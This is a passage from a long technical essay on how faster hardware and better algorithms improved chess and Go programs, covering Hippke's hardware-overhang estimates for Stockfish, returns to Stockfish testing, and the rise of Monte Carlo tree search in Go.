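Both programs show strong diminishing returns. Programmers often say that a doubling is worth 70 points, which Hippke calls "forum wisdom". Houdini 3 gained more than that at every step up to four million positions, while Stockfish 8's gains stayed below 70 from about two million onward. Hippke concluded that the rate depends on the program. Stockfish 8 may have gained less because it already played so well at a million positions per move that many of its games against itself were draws.

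### Matching positions to years

Kasparov's rating was about 2850. Stockfish 8 reaches that rating when it searches between 68,300 and 136,500 positions per move, or roughly 83,000 if its rating rises evenly between those two figures. The next step is to find when a home computer could search that many.

Hippke's two experiments gave different dates. In 2020 he converted speeds into millions of instructions per second and arrived at the 486 of 1994. In 2021 he used measurements of Stockfish 8's speed on real processors and arrived at 1997. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's yearly rating list, which he used for comparison, the best programs for home computers reached Kasparov's level around 2006. He therefore estimated the hardware overhang in chess at about ten years. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), a study of how progress in several fields depends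 on computing, repeats the 1994 date without his revision.

The date of 1997 is hard to reconcile with the speeds that Hippke lists. The table multiplies three of them by the thinking time and reads the rating off his results:

| Processor | Year | Positions per second | Rating at 22.5 seconds per move | Rating at three minutes per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 | About 2550 | About 3000 |
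| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 | About 2980 | About 3205 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 | About 3250 | Above 3300 |

A 1995 computer easily passes 2850 at 22.5 seconds per move, and even a 1989 computer does at the pace of a world championship game. A date of 1997 fits only if the program has about three seconds per move, so the overhang may have been longer than ten years. However, Hippke puts the error in the speeds of older machines at "a factor of a few". If the 386 were three times slower than listed, its rating at three minutes per move would drop to about 2790.

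### How reliable is the estimate?

All of these ratings come from a chain of self-play matches, which probably exaggerate differences in strength. Hippke's companion post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), reports that Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than version 3 in the Stockfish team's own matches, but only 379 points stronger on the CCRL list, which includes many other programs. If self-play exaggerated every loss in Hippke's chain by the same ratio, Stockfish 8 would lose less strength on slow machines than he found. It would then reach 2850 with about 23,000 positions per move instead of 83,000, which would make the overhang longer. Applying this ratio is only a guess, because it comes from comparing two versions of a program rather than two speeds of the same one.

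The estimate could be too high or too low because it combines ratings from different scales. The starting rating of 3302 comes from games between programs, the comparison with earlier programs uses a different list, and Kasparov's 2850 comes from games between people. If a CCRL rating of 2950 corresponded to a human rating of 2850, Stockfish 8 would need about 50% more positions to match Kasparov.

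Hippke played only 100 games at each of the first steps. If 80% of those games were draws, the 14-point loss at the first step has a margin of error of about 31 points either way, so it could be zero. Over the first four steps the errors combine to about 60 points either way, which moves the date by less than one doubling of speed. For the second half of the chain he raised the number of games to 1,000, but the results still jump from 53 points to 175 and back to 86, which is too much for chance. Small timing delays may have caused this if he continued to control the games by the clock, because his computer needed only 9 milliseconds per move at 68,300 positions and about half a millisecond at 4,300. The smooth Houdini 3 figures suggest that the general shape of the curve is right.

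Old computers also had far less memory than Hippke's, but they needed less, because the main use of memory is the transposition table and a slow computer has few positions to store. Belle's one-megabyte table held about 131,000 positions, enough for a whole search of 83,000. Hippke also reports that the size of the table changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Stockfish 8 uses instructions that old processors lack, so they would need a special version, which might run faster than the one he assumed.

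Hippke set Deep Blue's rating at 2900 "a bit arbitrarily". At that rating, Stockfish 8 needs about 100,000 positions to play as well as Deep Blue did with 23 billion, or 230,000 times fewer. The confidence interval for Deep Blue's rating runs from 2675 to 3125, so the ratio could be anywhere from 35,000 to 750,000. This ratio does not measure how much less computation Stockfish 8 needs, because the two programs do different amounts of work per position.

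Vladimir Kramnik, who became world champion after Kasparov, thought that Deep Blue was weaker than its result suggested. In his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), a history of matches between people and computers, he says that he prepared for a match planned for 2001 by going through the 1997 games with the program Fritz on a laptop. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten in positions that required deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better one in strategic positions. This is one player's impression, and he does not say how much time Fritz had per move. If he was right, ordinary computers caught up with Deep Blue in about four years. Programs for home computers would then have been closer to Deep Blue's level in 1997 than a rating of 2900 for Deep Blue implies.

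### Running the old program on the new machine

The results so far compare old and new programs at the speed of old computers. The opposite comparison runs them at the speed of new computers. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed making both comparisons and offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. He divided progress into better programs, bigger computers, and programs better adapted to bigger computers. The first comparison measures improvement at the speed the old program was designed for. The second also includes adaptation, because the old program was not designed to make good use of so much speed.

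Hippke's graphs show that Stockfish 8 needed only about a fiftieth of the computation that Fritz used to win the 1995 world computer championship to match Fritz at that level. But Fritz could not reach the strength of programs from 2015 with any amount of computation. A figure for how much programs have improved is therefore misleading without the level of play it applies to.

Large gaps are also hard to measure. Hippke matched Rebel 6, one of the best programs of the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on the same computer, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games. A perfect score shows that the gap is huge but gives no way to calculate its size. In *The future of computer chess*, a discussion between chess programmers, syzygy (2025) commented on a match between the 2005 program Fruit 2.1 and a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network. Fruit lost heavily even though it had 1,000 times as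 much thinking time, or about ten doublings.

Hippke also ran a more even contest between two versions of Stockfish, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. Version 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match version 13, so better programming contributed about five doublings. Good home processors became about eight times as fast over the same period, which added about three more.

Hippke also found that eight times as much computation closed 189 points of the gap. He concluded that faster computers explain 30% to 50% of the progress and better programs the rest. The 189 points are hard to reconcile with a gap of 379 points. Another fourfold increase in computation would have had to close the remaining 190 points, which would raise the gain per doubling from 63 points to 95. With diminishing returns, the gain should fall. The real gap in these matches was perhaps smaller than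 379 points. Hippke also tested only games of 30 seconds or less. He expected longer games to give the same result but did not check.

### How newer programs use fewer positions

Null-move pruning and late-move reductions, which lower the branching factor, explain much of why 83,000 positions can now be enough.

Null-move pruning lets the opponent move twice in a row and stops searching the line if the position is still good enough for the side that skipped its turn. This is usually safe because having the move is nearly always an advantage, and it takes little time because the program searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. With a branching factor of 6, a search that is two plies shallower takes about 1/36 as long, so the test adds about 3% to the work for a good chance of avoiding the rest. The method fails in positions where every move worsens the player's position, which occur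 mostly in endgames, so programs restrict its use there.

Late-move reductions depend on good move ordering, because the program searches only the first few moves on its list to full depth. Suppose a position has 35 moves that must all be searched. The program searches four to full depth and the other 31 two plies less deeply, which takes 1/36 as much work per move. The total work is 4 + 31/36 = 4.9 full searches instead of 35, or about 14%. If a reduced search gives a surprisingly good result, the program searches that move again to full depth. It still misses a strong move that looks bad in the shallower search.

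A search of 83,000 positions reaches about 6 plies with a branching factor of 6, and about 16 plies with a branching factor of 2. The deeper search leaves out most of the tree and often misses something, but the program gains more from following the likely lines 10 plies further than it loses from these mistakes.

Automatic tuning improves each evaluation without making it slower. A hand-written evaluation function has hundreds of weights, such as the value of a rook on an open file. A tuning program changes many of them slightly at random, plays games between the altered versions, and moves the weights towards those of the winner. The tuned program does the same arithmetic on the old computer, but with better weights.

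The fourth idea was to replace the hand-written function with a small neural network, called an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Stockfish adopted it in 2020. The network's inputs record which piece stands on which square relative to the king. Each input has a list of numbers, and the first layer adds together the lists for the pieces on the board. If there are 30 pieces besides the kings and each list has 256 numbers, calculating the sum from scratch takes 7,680 additions. An ordinary move changes the square of one piece, so the program can subtract one list and add another, which takes 512 operations. It recalculates the whole sum only when the king moves. The layers after the first are small enough for an ordinary processor to compute quickly.

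A network of this kind takes more computing time per position than a simple hand-written function but judges positions much better. According to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a paper on occasional cheating with chess programs, NNUE brought Stockfish large gains while its search stayed fast. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) claims, without measuring it, that programs such as Deep Blue and early Stockfish had become limited by the chess mastery of the people who wrote their evaluation functions. Hippke's ladder gives this claim some support, since Stockfish 8, which had a hand-written function, gained only 14 points from its last doubling of speed, but draws between two copies of a very strong program could also explain the small gain.

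### The computing power behind the better programs

A program that runs on a 486 may have needed modern computers for its development. Stockfish's developers test nearly every proposed change on Fishtest, a public system that spreads games across volunteers' computers. Most changes are worth only one or two Elo points. A gain of 2 points raises the scoring rate from 50% to 50.29%. If 60% of games are draws, it takes about 48,000 games for this gain to be twice its standard error. Fishtest reduces the number of games by stopping a match as soon as the result is clear enough.

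Hippke says that a Stockfish test game with 30 seconds per side takes about a minute, so 48,000 games take one processor core 33 days. By his measurements, a core of a 2021 processor searches about 35 times as many positions per second as a Pentium III of 1999, so the 1999 computer would need more than three years to play the same games. Programmers in the 1990s could have played shorter games, but they could not have tested thousands of small changes this way. When the Stockfish team released version 17.1 in 2025, it wrote that reliable access to testing resources is "key for the progress of the engine".

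Training the networks also takes computing power. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that the developers trained the network for version 14, in 2021, on graphics processors. The project behind Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a much larger neural network, supplied billions of training positions. Version 16 dropped the hand-written function in 2023. For version 18, released in January 2026, Stockfish's developers used more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. They report a gain of up to 46 points over version 17. They also say that the program is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, but they give no test of this.

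Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took more computation to produce than the old program's developers had available. Opening books and tables of solved endgames are easy to switch off, but tuned weights are part of the program, and Hippke's experiments left them in. Programmers in 1994 could have written null-move pruning and late-move reductions in a few lines, and to that extent his overhang of ten years or more was real, but they could not have found Stockfish 8's weights and pruning limits with the computers they had. How much of the strength comes from each is unknown, since nobody has tried to build a modern program with only the testing that was possible in 1994.

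### What more testing buys

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated how Stockfish's progress depends on the amount of testing. They used an equation from the economics of growth:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the program's efficiency, so doubling A means playing equally well with half the computation. I is the research input, measured as the number of tests Fishtest completes per day, and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent λ measures how strongly more testing speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the program improves.

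Using data from 2013 to 2024, they estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. On these estimates, doubling the number of tests would make progress 31% faster, and each doubling of efficiency would make it 28% slower at the same level of testing. They put the return to research effort, r = λ/β, at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. In the long run, each doubling of testing would therefore bring 0.825 doublings of efficiency.

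A simpler method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency, 55% per year, by that of testing, 23%, which gives a return of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues think this is about three times too high, because the division is only valid once efficiency and testing have both grown steadily for a long time.

Their own estimate has several weaknesses, some of which they point out. The link between testing and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the model with testing predicted the last fifth of the data only slightly better than a model without it. Volunteers may also donate more computing when progress looks promising, so progress could be causing some of the testing. The sudden improvement from NNUE in 2020 is hard to fit into a model of steady growth, so they had to allow for random jumps. The number of tests also leaves out the computing power used to train networks, which became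 important that same year. Every test needs both a programmer's idea and computing time, so the estimate cannot show what more computing would achieve without more ideas.

*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a return of 1.25 for software research and credits it to Erdil and colleagues' findings in fields including computer vision and chess. Their figure for chess alone is a third lower. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that if better software also did the research, so that research input grew in step with software efficiency, progress would accelerate if the return was above 1 and slow down if it was below 1.

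For chess, the estimated return to research, r, depends on how many rating points equal one doubling of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues used a constant 99 points, on the advice of a major Stockfish contributor. Houdini 3 gained more than 99 points per doubling below a million positions per move and fewer above two million. In their equation, r is inversely proportional to this figure, so it rises from 0.825 at 99 points to 1.03 at Houdini's 79 points and 1.17 at the programmers' usual 70. Self-play exaggerates rating gains, but some of the exaggeration may cancel out because both the progress and the 99 points come from Stockfish's matches against itself. Even so, the Stockfish data do not settle whether r is above or below 1.

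## Go programs before 2006

Alpha-beta search with a quick evaluation function let chess programs play better on faster computers, but the same combination failed in Go. Programmers spent thirty years writing human knowledge of the game into their programs. According to *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011), the resulting programs evaluated positions at best as well as weak amateurs.

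In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move. A player captures a block of connected enemy stones by filling the last empty intersection next to it. Players may not normally fill an intersection that enemy stones surround, so a group that encloses two separate empty intersections, called eyes, is safe from capture. Such a group is alive, and a group that cannot escape capture is dead. Under Chinese rules, each player scores one point for every intersection that their living stones occupy or enclose.

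### Why alpha-beta search failed

Against chess's 35 or so legal moves per position, Go programmers faced about 250 on the full board, in games of about 150 moves, by the figures in *Strategic Evaluation in Complex Domains*. Researchers often use a 9×9 board instead, where the number falls from 82 at the start to about 30 late in the game, so 55 is a reasonable average. The best-case formula for alpha-beta search gives these numbers of positions at the final ply:

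| Depth in plies | Chess (35 moves) | 9×9 Go (55 moves) | 19×19 Go (250 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,449 | 6,049 | 124,999 |
| 6 | 85,749 | 332,749 | 31 million |
| 8 | 3 million | 18 million | 7.8 billion |
| 10 | 105 million | 1 billion | 2 trillion |
| 12 | 3.7 billion | 55 billion | 488 trillion |

Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, enough to search 12 plies deep in chess. At the same speed it would have reached 10 plies on the small Go board and 8 on the large one. Gelly and Silver note that the effect of a Go move may appear only 50 or 100 moves later, far beyond the reach of an 8-ply search.

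No Go program came near that speed, because evaluating a position took so long. Martin Müller writes in *Counting the Score* that early programs lacked the computing power for any look-ahead with a full-board evaluation. A program that evaluated 100 positions per second would get through 18,000 in three minutes. That is enough for a two-ply search on the 19×19 board, but a three-ply search takes at least 62,749. The lecture slides *MCTS for Computer Go* also show that older programs searched two or three plies.

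Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, called the evaluation function, rather than the number of moves, "the biggest obstacle in Computer Go". They estimated that the smallest tree that would solve 9×9 Go has about 10^85 positions, compared with 10^123 for chess, yet programs still played 9×9 Go badly. They rejected the explanation that too few people had worked on the small board.

In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough estimate of who is ahead at almost any point in the game. The obvious equivalent in Go is counting each player's stones and the empty points that only those stones touch. This is quick but accurate only when the board is nearly full. In Bouzy and Cazenave's experiments, reaching that stage took about 160 moves on the 9×9 board and 720 on the 19×19 board. Human players stop after about 60 and 250 moves respectively, because they can see which groups are dead. A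 program that relied on the simple count would have to search hundreds of plies before the count became useful.

To evaluate a position before the end of the game, the program must decide which groups will live, and a mistake can greatly change the estimated score. If a black group covers 20 points, calling it alive gives Black those points and calling it dead gives them to White, a difference of 40. For comparison, White typically receives only 5.5 or 6.5 points as compensation for moving second. Müller adds that many good moves, such as strengthening a weak group, hardly increase a player's territory, so a program that only counts territory plays greedily and spreads its stones too thinly.

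Alpha-beta search worked in Go when the goal was exact. Thomas Wolf's program GoTools used it to decide whether a fully enclosed group could live, and Bouzy and Cazenave report that it solved problems at the level of a strong amateur (5 dan) and found an error in a published collection. But it could only handle enclosed areas with at most 13 empty points, which seldom occur in real games.

### Patterns, local searches and hand-written rules

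Programmers therefore relied mostly on Go knowledge. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, a program typically had several thousand hand-made patterns that suggested moves, rules for recognising eyes, an influence function that guessed the likely owner of each empty point, and separate searches for capturing blocks and for determining whether groups lived. Any search of the whole board was shallow and considered few moves.

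Many Faces of Go, by David Fotland, first ran local alpha-beta searches to decide which blocks and groups were alive. It then searched the whole board, using patterns to propose moves and the local results to help evaluate positions. According to Müller, the deeper part of this search considered only moves that saved or killed weak groups, so it worked mainly as a quiescence search. GNU Go, a free program, used patterns and specialised searches to find local goals, such as capturing a block or connecting two groups. It estimated the value of each legal move from the goals the move served.

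In both designs the evaluation depended on the results of many small searches. On a faster computer, the program could read each local fight more deeply, but the extra speed could not correct a wrong rule or supply a relation between two fights that the programmer had left out. Müller gives the example of two corners that are each safe on their own but can both be threatened by a single move. A program that judges them separately loses one of them.

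### How strong the programs were

Go players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, extra stones that the weaker player places before the game begins. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. A difference of one rank is worth about one stone.

From 1987 to 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, the main tournament for Go programs, played against three strong young players. Couëtoux and colleagues record that Goliath was the first program to win with a 17-stone handicap, in 1991, and that Handtalk won with 11 stones in 1997. By the last Ing Cup in 2000, no program had won with nine stones, the largest handicap in regular use.

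Some results looked better, such as Handtalk's wins against people, after which it received a Japanese diploma for 3 kyu. But an opponent who knew a program's weaknesses could do much better against it, as Levy had shown in chess against Cray Blitz. Janice Kim beat Handtalk in 1998 after giving it more than 20 stones. In the same year, Müller beat Many Faces of Go at the US Go Congress after giving it 29 stones. His *Computer Go Survey* (2000) includes the game.

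There is little evidence of how much faster computers helped these programs, and there seems to be no counterpart to Thompson's matches with Belle. Fotland rated one version of Many Faces at 16 kyu, and a later version, running on a fast workstation, earned a 12 kyu rating in hundreds of games against people on the Internet Go Server. Both the program and the machine had improved, so the four-rank gain doesn't show the effect of speed alone. The Ing Cup results have the same problem. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months to two years, there were three or four doublings between 1991 and 1997, when programs gained six stones. Each doubling would then have added 1.5 to 2 stones if Handtalk's better programming had contributed nothing, which is hard to believe. A survey of the field in the ICGA Journal called chess-style look-ahead "powerless in Go" and described computer Go as waiting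 for new ideas.

### Brügmann's random games

*Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) describes Gobble, a 9×9 program written by the physicist Bernd Brügmann. Gobble played many nearly random games, or playouts, from the current position to the end, where the score can be counted exactly. It therefore needed no evaluation function for unfinished positions. Apart from the rules, its only knowledge was that a player should not fill one of a group's last two eyes. Without that restriction, a random player would destroy its own living groups.

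Gobble kept a list of moves for each side, ordered by the average result of the playouts in which that side had made the move. Each new playout followed the two lists, with random changes of order that became rarer as the calculation went on. Brügmann borrowed this gradual reduction of randomness from simulated annealing, a method for finding good solutions among a vast number of possibilities. Each playout updated the averages of nearly all its moves, not only the first, which saved a great deal of computing.

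The error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of playouts. Brügmann calculated that if results vary by about 100 points, estimating a move's value to within one point takes about 10,000 playouts. His personal computer, which had a 286 processor, took about a minute to run several hundred. At 400 playouts the error is 100/√400, or 5 points, which is more than the difference between most moves.

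Brügmann checked the method on the empty board. After 10,000 playouts, Gobble valued moves in the centre at about 5 points and moves at the edge much lower, which matches a basic lesson for human beginners. The four corners should have had equal values because the board is symmetrical, but their values ranged from 0.9 to 2.1. In 20 games against Many Faces of Go at various handicaps, the plain version of Gobble needed about three extra stones to have a chance of winning. Brügmann estimated that its successor, which gave its four best moves a second round of playouts, played at about 25 kyu. That is better than a human beginner but much weaker than the knowledge-based programs. Few people followed up the method for several years.

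### More playouts in 2003

Bruno Bouzy, whose program Indigo used hand-written Go knowledge, returned to Monte Carlo Go with Bernard Helmstetter. Their *Developments on Monte Carlo Go* (2003) describes two programs, Olga and Oleg, which played 7,000 and 10,000 random 9×9 games (playouts) per second on a 2 GHz computer. In 100-game matches, Oleg with 10,000 playouts beat Oleg with 1,000 by an average of 12.7 points, while Oleg with 100,000 beat the 10,000-playout version by only 3.2.

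Each increase is tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, so the gain fell from 3.8 points per doubling to about 1. The margins have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the second gain is uncertain, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

On the 9×9 board Oleg beat Indigo by 4.9 points on average, and Indigo beat Olga by 1.8. Oleg and Olga had almost no Go knowledge but played about as well as Indigo, which had a great deal. Both lost to GNU Go by more than 30 points. On the full board Oleg used 50,000 playouts per move, took about three hours per game, and lost seven games to GNU Go by an average of 83 points.

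Bouzy and Helmstetter also combined playouts with a two-ply search. For each of its own moves, Olga estimated every reply by playouts and assumed that the opponent would choose the reply with the lowest estimate. This version needed about two hours per game, compared with ten minutes for the one-ply version, and played slightly worse, by 2.1 points.

Their statistical explanation assumes 11 equally good replies. If each estimate has an error of about one point, the lowest will be about 1.6 points below the true value. Choosing the minimum therefore favors underestimated replies as well as good ones. Spreading the playouts evenly over thousands of pairs of moves makes the errors larger.

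### The 2006 sampling study

Yoshimoto, Yoshizoe and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go* (2006), measured how much Monte Carlo Go improves with more playouts. They used up to 128 processors to run as many as 2.56 million playouts per move on the 9×9 board. In each match, a program played 200 games against a copy of itself with four times as many playouts, from 10,000 against 40,000 up to 640,000 against 2.56 million.

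The tests compared three versions of the program. The basic one played at random except that it did not fill its own eyes. The second chose a capturing move half the time when one was available. The third also stopped sampling a move once its average was clearly worse than another's, leaving more playouts for the other moves.

In all three versions, the advantage of the copy with more playouts shrank as the number of playouts grew. It shrank faster in the improved versions, where the winning rate fell to around 55%. By the Elo formula, that is 35 points for two doublings, or about 17 per doubling. Fritz 6 still gained 34 to 53 points per doubling at twelve plies. With 200 games, the 95% interval for a 55% score runs from 48% to 62%, so the last increase may have brought no gain.

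One detail of the rules may have exaggerated the decline. The study gave White no compensation for moving second, and on a small board the first move is a large advantage. As both copies improve, Black wins more of the games whichever copy plays Black, which pulls the score towards 50%, as draws do in chess. Two other results suggest that this was not the main cause. Bouzy and Helmstetter found a similar decline when measuring in points, where the effect does not arise. The second version also beat the basic one at every number of playouts, and its winning rate did not fall as the number rose.

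### Why averaging stops helping

Part of the decline is ordinary sampling error. Bouzy and Helmstetter found that the results of random 9×9 games vary by about 45 points in the opening and middle game. If the program divides its playouts evenly among 82 first moves, the error of each average is:

| Playouts in all | Playouts per move | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 122 | 4.1 |
| 40,000 | 488 | 2.0 |
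| 160,000 | 1,951 | 1.0 |
| 640,000 | 7,805 | 0.5 |
| 2.56 million | 31,220 | 0.25 |

The first fourfold increase removes about two points of error and the last only a quarter of a point.

More playouts do not reduce a second error. The average converges on a move's result when both sides then play at random, which can be very different from its result against good play. Suppose move A makes a threat that gains 10 points if the opponent ignores it and loses 5 if the opponent finds the one correct answer among 40 replies. Move B always gains 3 points. A random opponent answers the threat once in 40 times, so A averages (39 × 10 − 5)/40, or about 9.6 points. The program therefore plays A and loses 5 points to a good opponent. Brügmann noticed this fault in Gobble, which made pointless threats that any opponent would answer.

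If the correct answer is a capture and the playouts choose captures half the time, the average for A falls to (10 − 5)/2, or 2.5 points, and the program correctly plays B. The preference for captures is a small piece of Go knowledge, but it corrects a mistake that the program would still make with any number of uniformly random playouts.

Yoshimoto and colleagues also took positions from 58 professional games and compared each program's moves with those of a reference program that ran 64 million playouts per position. When the programs ran more playouts, their moves came closer to the reference program's. But the reference program also averaged random games and had the same fault, so the comparison measures how quickly the averages settle rather than how good the moves are.

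### Speed or ideas

A lack of ideas, more than slow computers, limited the knowledge-based programs. Faster computers helped them read local fights, but at Deep Blue's speed they would have searched the whole board only eight plies ahead, and they had no reliable way to evaluate the resulting positions.

Monte Carlo Go was limited first by computing speed and then by a lack of ideas. Brügmann's computer ran several hundred playouts a minute, so it would have needed about 20 minutes per move to run the 10,000 that Bouzy and Helmstetter later recommended. A 1993 IBM workstation did in a few seconds what his computer did in a minute, so it could have run 10,000 in one or two minutes. Someone with such a workstation could probably have matched Indigo on the small board ten years before Oleg did. This is a hardware overhang by the earlier-date test, though GNU Go would still have beaten such a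 program easily.

The eight doublings from 10,000 to 2.56 million playouts added less and less playing strength. Yoshimoto and colleagues concluded that better hardware could not keep improving Monte Carlo Go, and recommended improving the playouts instead. Their evidence supports this for the 9×9 board and for programs that average playouts without a tree. They had little evidence from the full board beyond seven slow games, and speed may have remained a limit there for longer. The conclusion did not hold for programs that used the results of earlier playouts to grow a search tree. Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone, which worked this way, had already won a tournament in 2006.

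## Monte Carlo tree search in Go, 2006 to 2015

Crazy Stone won the 9×9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. Like earlier Monte Carlo programs, it judged moves by playouts. The earlier programs mostly kept one average result for each move they could play immediately. Crazy Stone also kept averages for the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on, in a tree that grew during the search. Programmers call this method Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, and by 2013 all the strong Go programs used it.

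### How the search works

Couëtoux and colleagues divide the method into four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree, choosing the one with the highest score at each position.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a position that is not in the tree, it adds that position.
3. Simulation: it runs one playout from there to the end of the game.
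4. Backpropagation: it updates the counts of playouts and wins for every position it passed through in the tree.

Most programs then play the move that received the most playouts. They score each playout only as a win or a loss, ignoring the margin. According to Gelly and Silver, this works better than counting points because the program takes risks when it is behind and plays safely when it is ahead.

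In the selection step the program has to divide its playouts between moves that have done well so far and moves it has hardly tried. The best-known rule for this is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. It gives each move the score

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the share of the move's playouts that ended in a win, n is the number of those playouts, N is the number of playouts that have passed through the position, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the move receives more playouts and grows slowly while the program tries other moves.

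Suppose that a position has had 100 playouts, divided between two moves, and that c is 1:

| Move | Playouts | Wins | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 48 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

The program tries B next, although A has won more often. If B loses the next five playouts, its score drops to 0.83 and the program returns to A. If B wins them, the program keeps trying it.

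On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side. This removes much of the error that limited Monte Carlo programs without a tree. In the earlier example, plain averaging valued the threat at 9.6 points, although it loses 5 points against the one correct reply among 40. A tree search keeps separate results for each reply. It soon finds that one is much better for the opponent and sends most further playouts there, so the value of the threat falls towards −5.

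The threat's estimated value falls only gradually, because the average still includes playouts from the 39 wrong replies, which let the threat gain 10 points. If a fifth of the playouts follow wrong replies, the average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 points. Couëtoux and colleagues say that MCTS programs overvalue such threats for this reason and often waste them early in the game. UCT provably converges to the minimax value as the number of playouts grows, but in the worst case it needs far more playouts than any computer could run.

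### Crazy Stone, MoGo and shared statistics

GNU Go has a fixed rating of 1800 on the Computer Go Server, where programs play each other continuously. Gelly and Silver list Bouzy's Indigo, which ran playouts without a tree, at about 1400 on the 9×9 board in 2006. The first version of Crazy Stone passed 1800. By 2007 both Crazy Stone and MoGo, a program from the University of Paris-Sud, were rated about 2500, and by 2010 three programs had reached 2700.

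MoGo was the first Go program to use UCT. It also had better playouts. Beyond the edge of the tree, it answered each move by trying four rules in order:

1. If the last move left some of its own stones open to immediate capture, save them.
2. Otherwise, if the area around the last move matches one of a few small patterns, play there.
3. Otherwise, capture something if possible.
4. Otherwise, play at random.

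These rules are far simpler than the thousands of patterns in older programs. They are meant to produce plausible local sequences, not the best move. Gelly and Silver found that a playout rule that plays better on its own does not necessarily make the whole program stronger. Couëtoux and colleagues explain that it matters more for Black's and White's mistakes to roughly cancel out, so that the playout preserves the balance of the position it started from.

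MoGo's other main improvement was rapid action value estimation, or RAVE. It builds on Brügmann's idea of crediting a playout's result to all its moves, not only the first, but it keeps separate statistics at every position in the tree. Each playout adds one result to the ordinary average of a single move there, but it adds a result to the RAVE averages of almost half the moves on the board. The RAVE average is available much sooner but is less reliable, because a move that is good later may be bad now. MoGo therefore combined the two averages, giving the RAVE average the weight

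β = √(k / (3N + k))

and the ordinary one the rest. N is again the number of playouts through the position, and k is the number at which the two count equally. With k = 1,000, RAVE has all the weight at first, half of it after 1,000 playouts and 18% after 10,000.

Gelly and Silver tested these versions in matches of 2,300 games against GNU Go on the 9×9 board. In the third version, the program also started each new move in the tree with an estimated value, which it had learned from games against itself:

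| Version of MoGo | Playouts per move | Scoring rate against GNU Go | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | 3,000 | 24% | −200 |
| With RAVE | 3,000 | 50% to 60% | 0 to +70 |
| With RAVE and learned values | 3,000 | 69% | +139 |
| With RAVE and learned values | 10,000 | 82% | +263 |

At 3,000 playouts per move, the two ideas together added 339 points. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 playouts (1.7 doublings) added 124 points, or 72 per doubling. At that rate, the program without the two ideas would have needed about 25 times as many playouts to match the program with them. The true factor is probably smaller, since doubling the playouts tends to help a weaker program more. The comparison is also based on equal playouts rather than equal time, and RAVE takes some time to update.

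Gelly and Silver report that the 2007 version was the first program to beat a professional on the 9×9 board. On the full board, it reached 2 kyu against people on the KGS server, where the best programs without MCTS had reached 5 kyu.

### What a doubling of playouts was worth

One of MoGo's developers measured how much it gained from more playouts by matching it against GNU Go on the 19×19 board. With one million playouts for the whole game, MoGo won half its games. With two, four and eight million, it won 61%, 79% and 84%. That is a gain of 287 points over three doublings, or about 100 per doubling, the same as Newborn's rule for early chess programs. When GNU Go received handicap stones, a doubling was worth a little less than one stone. The matches had at most 400 games each, too few to show whether the gain was shrinking. Gelly and Silver also reported about 100 points per doubling on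 the 13×13 board, and thought the gain might be greater on 19×19.

The gain does shrink. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, had MoGo play against a copy of itself with twice as many playouts per move. The Elo formula converts their scores to these gains:

| Playouts per move | 19×19: score of the copy with more | Gain | 9×9: score of the copy with more | Gain |
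|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 90.5% | 392 | 71.1% | 156 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 84.5% | 295 | 68.7% | 137 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 80.2% | 243 | 66.5% | 119 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 58.5% | 60 | 61.0% | 78 |

Early doublings help far more on the large board than on the small one, because 1,000 playouts come to only about three for each legal first move on the large board. Between 1,000 and 256,000 playouts, the gain from a doubling fell by half on the small board and by 85% on the large one, where it ended up smaller than on the small board. Draws explain part of the decline in chess but not in Go, where White's compensation usually includes half a point, which makes draws impossible. The gain also shrank in Havannah, a game of connecting stones. A program playing a copy of itself with half as many playouts won 63% of games with 100 playouts, but only 52% with 10,000.

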